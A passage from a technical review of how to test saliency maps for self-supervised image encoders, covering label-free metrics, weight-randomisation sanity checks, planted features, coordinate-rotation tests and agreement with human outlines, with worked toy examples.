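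Møller and colleagues tried a metric that needs no labels. They divide the cosine similarity between the representations of the masked and original images by the fraction of the image that the mask keeps. This strongly rewards small masks. For SimCLR, a mask that keeps about 21% of a VOC image with a similarity of 0.90 scores 4.33, while one that keeps about 6% of a COCO image with a similarity of 0.82 scores 14.09. By the same formula, a mask that kept 1% of an image with a similarity of 0.2 would score 20, even though it would lose most of the representation.

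The similarities also need a reference point. Keeping a random half of the pixels gives a similarity of 0.68 for SimCLR on VOC and 0.78 for SwAV, so 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds. Møller and colleagues warn that distances between representations are hard to interpret because the representations have so many dimensions.

Broader evaluations rely on added classifiers. *How to Probe* tests explanation methods on three self-supervised encoders (MoCov2, BYOL and DINO) and on vision-language models by training probes on their frozen representations. It does the same for encoders trained with labels, to make the comparison fairer. The 2026 study of supervised contrastive learning also required an added classifier. There still seems to be no standard, entirely label-free benchmark for representations.

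### Randomising the weights

Another test checks only whether the map depends on what the model has learned, so it needs no standard for which inputs are important. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaces a model's trained weights with random ones and redraws the map. The paper randomises either the whole network, at once or progressively, or a single layer while the others stay fixed. For example, the gradient of the linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. If a method's map stays the same, the method cannot help anyone find out what the model learned.

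Adebayo and colleagues also compared a normally trained model with one trained on shuffled labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that, for a handwritten zero, most methods gave very similar-looking maps for the two models. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they compared maps numerically with measures such as rank correlation and structural similarity. For some methods, these measures revealed differences between maps that looked alike, so a test should include both visual and numerical comparisons.

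Randomising the weights works for an encoder without any labels, provided the user also recomputes the target. Suppose the three-pixel encoder's random weights give the units

h₁ = 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − x₃

For the input (3, 1, 5), the representation is (10.5, −1), and the self-similarity map changes from (3, 1, 0) to (4.25, −11.5, 22). The third pixel, which the trained encoder ignored, now has the largest value. A map that copied the image's brightness would be (3, 1, 5) both times, so it would fail the test.

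Shuffling labels has no direct equivalent here, but for a contrastive encoder, one could train a second model on false pairs, treating crops of different pictures as if they came from the same picture. This would destroy the information in the pairs, as shuffling does with labels.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to models that locate objects as well as name them, but it uses pre-trained detectors, which still have named outputs.

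Wickstrøm and colleagues compared REPEAT with other methods for explaining representations, using a version of the weight test that needs less computation. This version measures how much more complex a map becomes when the weights are random, on the assumption that random networks produce more disordered maps. REPEAT scored 0.48. RELAX (−0.08), plain gradients (−0.16), Integrated Gradients (−0.17) and Guided Backpropagation (−0.23) had negative scores, which count as failures.

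These results provide little evidence about the saliency maps, because Wickstrøm and colleagues tested the methods' uncertainty maps. The encoder had also learned from ImageNet labels. Moreover, complexity is an indirect measure of how much a map changes. If random weights moved all the bright pixels from the left of the image to the right, the map would change completely, but its complexity could stay the same.

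The score of 0.48 also cannot come from the entropies they report elsewhere, because the entropy of REPEAT's uncertainty maps could rise by at most about 9% before reaching its maximum. The test must use another measure of complexity.

The result of a weight test can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that Guided Backpropagation, which is well known for failing the original test, passed a modified version, as did plain gradients. The test is also easy to pass, since a map of fresh random noise would change with the weights too.

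### Planting a feature

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* modified the test to use images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. This provides a known answer to compare the map with, which is normally missing. The map should mark the digit if the model was trained to classify the digit, and the shape if it was trained to classify the shape. The maps did mark the relevant object, and they looked different from those of a random network.

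A saliency map can be tested without labels if the encoder's training determines which part of the picture it should depend on. One could train a contrastive encoder on pairs of pictures that share the left object but have unrelated objects on the right. To match the pairs, the encoder has to represent the left object, because the right one doesn't help. The encoder may still have learned something else, so before drawing any maps, the user should swap each object in turn and measure how much the representation changes.

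With a finished encoder, the user can plant a feature directly:

1. Add a patch to an image and encode the image with and without it.
2. Check that the representation has moved. If it hasn't, the encoder ignores the patch and the map should too.
3. Use the difference between the two representations as the weighting vector v, and draw the map.
4. Check whether the map marks the patch.

In the three-pixel autoencoder, raising the second pixel of (3, 1, 5) from 1 to 4 changes the representation from (3, 1) to (3, 4). The difference is (0, 3), and the map is (0, 3, 0), which marks only the planted change. Raising the third pixel doesn't change the representation.

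The self-similarity map of the altered image is (3, 4, 0), which also marks the first pixel. This isn't an error, because the representation still depends on that pixel. The test for self-similarity should therefore check whether the patch stands out more than it did before, not whether the rest of the map is blank.

Brocki and Chung planted a feature of this kind, a black square, and it exposed a fault in how they drew their maps. However, planted features are usually conspicuous, so a method that finds them may still miss subtler ones.

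### Changing the coordinates

The next test changes the model in a way that shouldn't affect the map. The user multiplies the encoder's output by a random rotation, recomputes everything that depends on the representation, such as concept vectors, and draws the map again. If the target involves the decoder, the decoder must first reverse the rotation. If the two maps differ by more than rounding error, the map depends on arbitrary coordinates. The test requires no labels, retraining or masked images.

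Self-similarity maps that use an inner product always pass, so for them the test only checks the code. The change should be one that the model's training doesn't rule out. An ordinary VAE should therefore be tested with swaps and sign flips instead of a rotation, and a plain autoencoder should also be tested with rescaling.

An edge detector applied to the image would pass this test perfectly because it doesn't use the encoder, but it would fail the weight test. The map of a single latent unit typically passes the weight test but fails this one, because it changes with both the weights and the coordinates. It therefore makes sense to require a map to pass both tests.

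### Agreement with people

Many studies check whether a map falls inside object outlines or boxes drawn by people. Møller and colleagues describe this as a proxy for agreement with how a person would explain the image's content. The check is a useful measure of whether people will find the map plausible, but it is weak evidence about the encoder.

Wickstrøm and colleagues' localisation scores for importance maps illustrate the problem. For a ResNet-50 on VOC, Guided Backpropagation and RELAX both score 0.86, compared with 0.67 for Integrated Gradients and 0.62 for plain gradients. Guided Backpropagation ties for first even though its maps partly reconstruct the image and barely depend on the target. With a vision transformer, it falls to 0.47, the same as plain gradients, probably because that network has no ReLUs for the method to modify.

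A correct map can also score badly. In the liver-scan retrieval system, the useful finding was that the maps agreed poorly with outlines of the liver.
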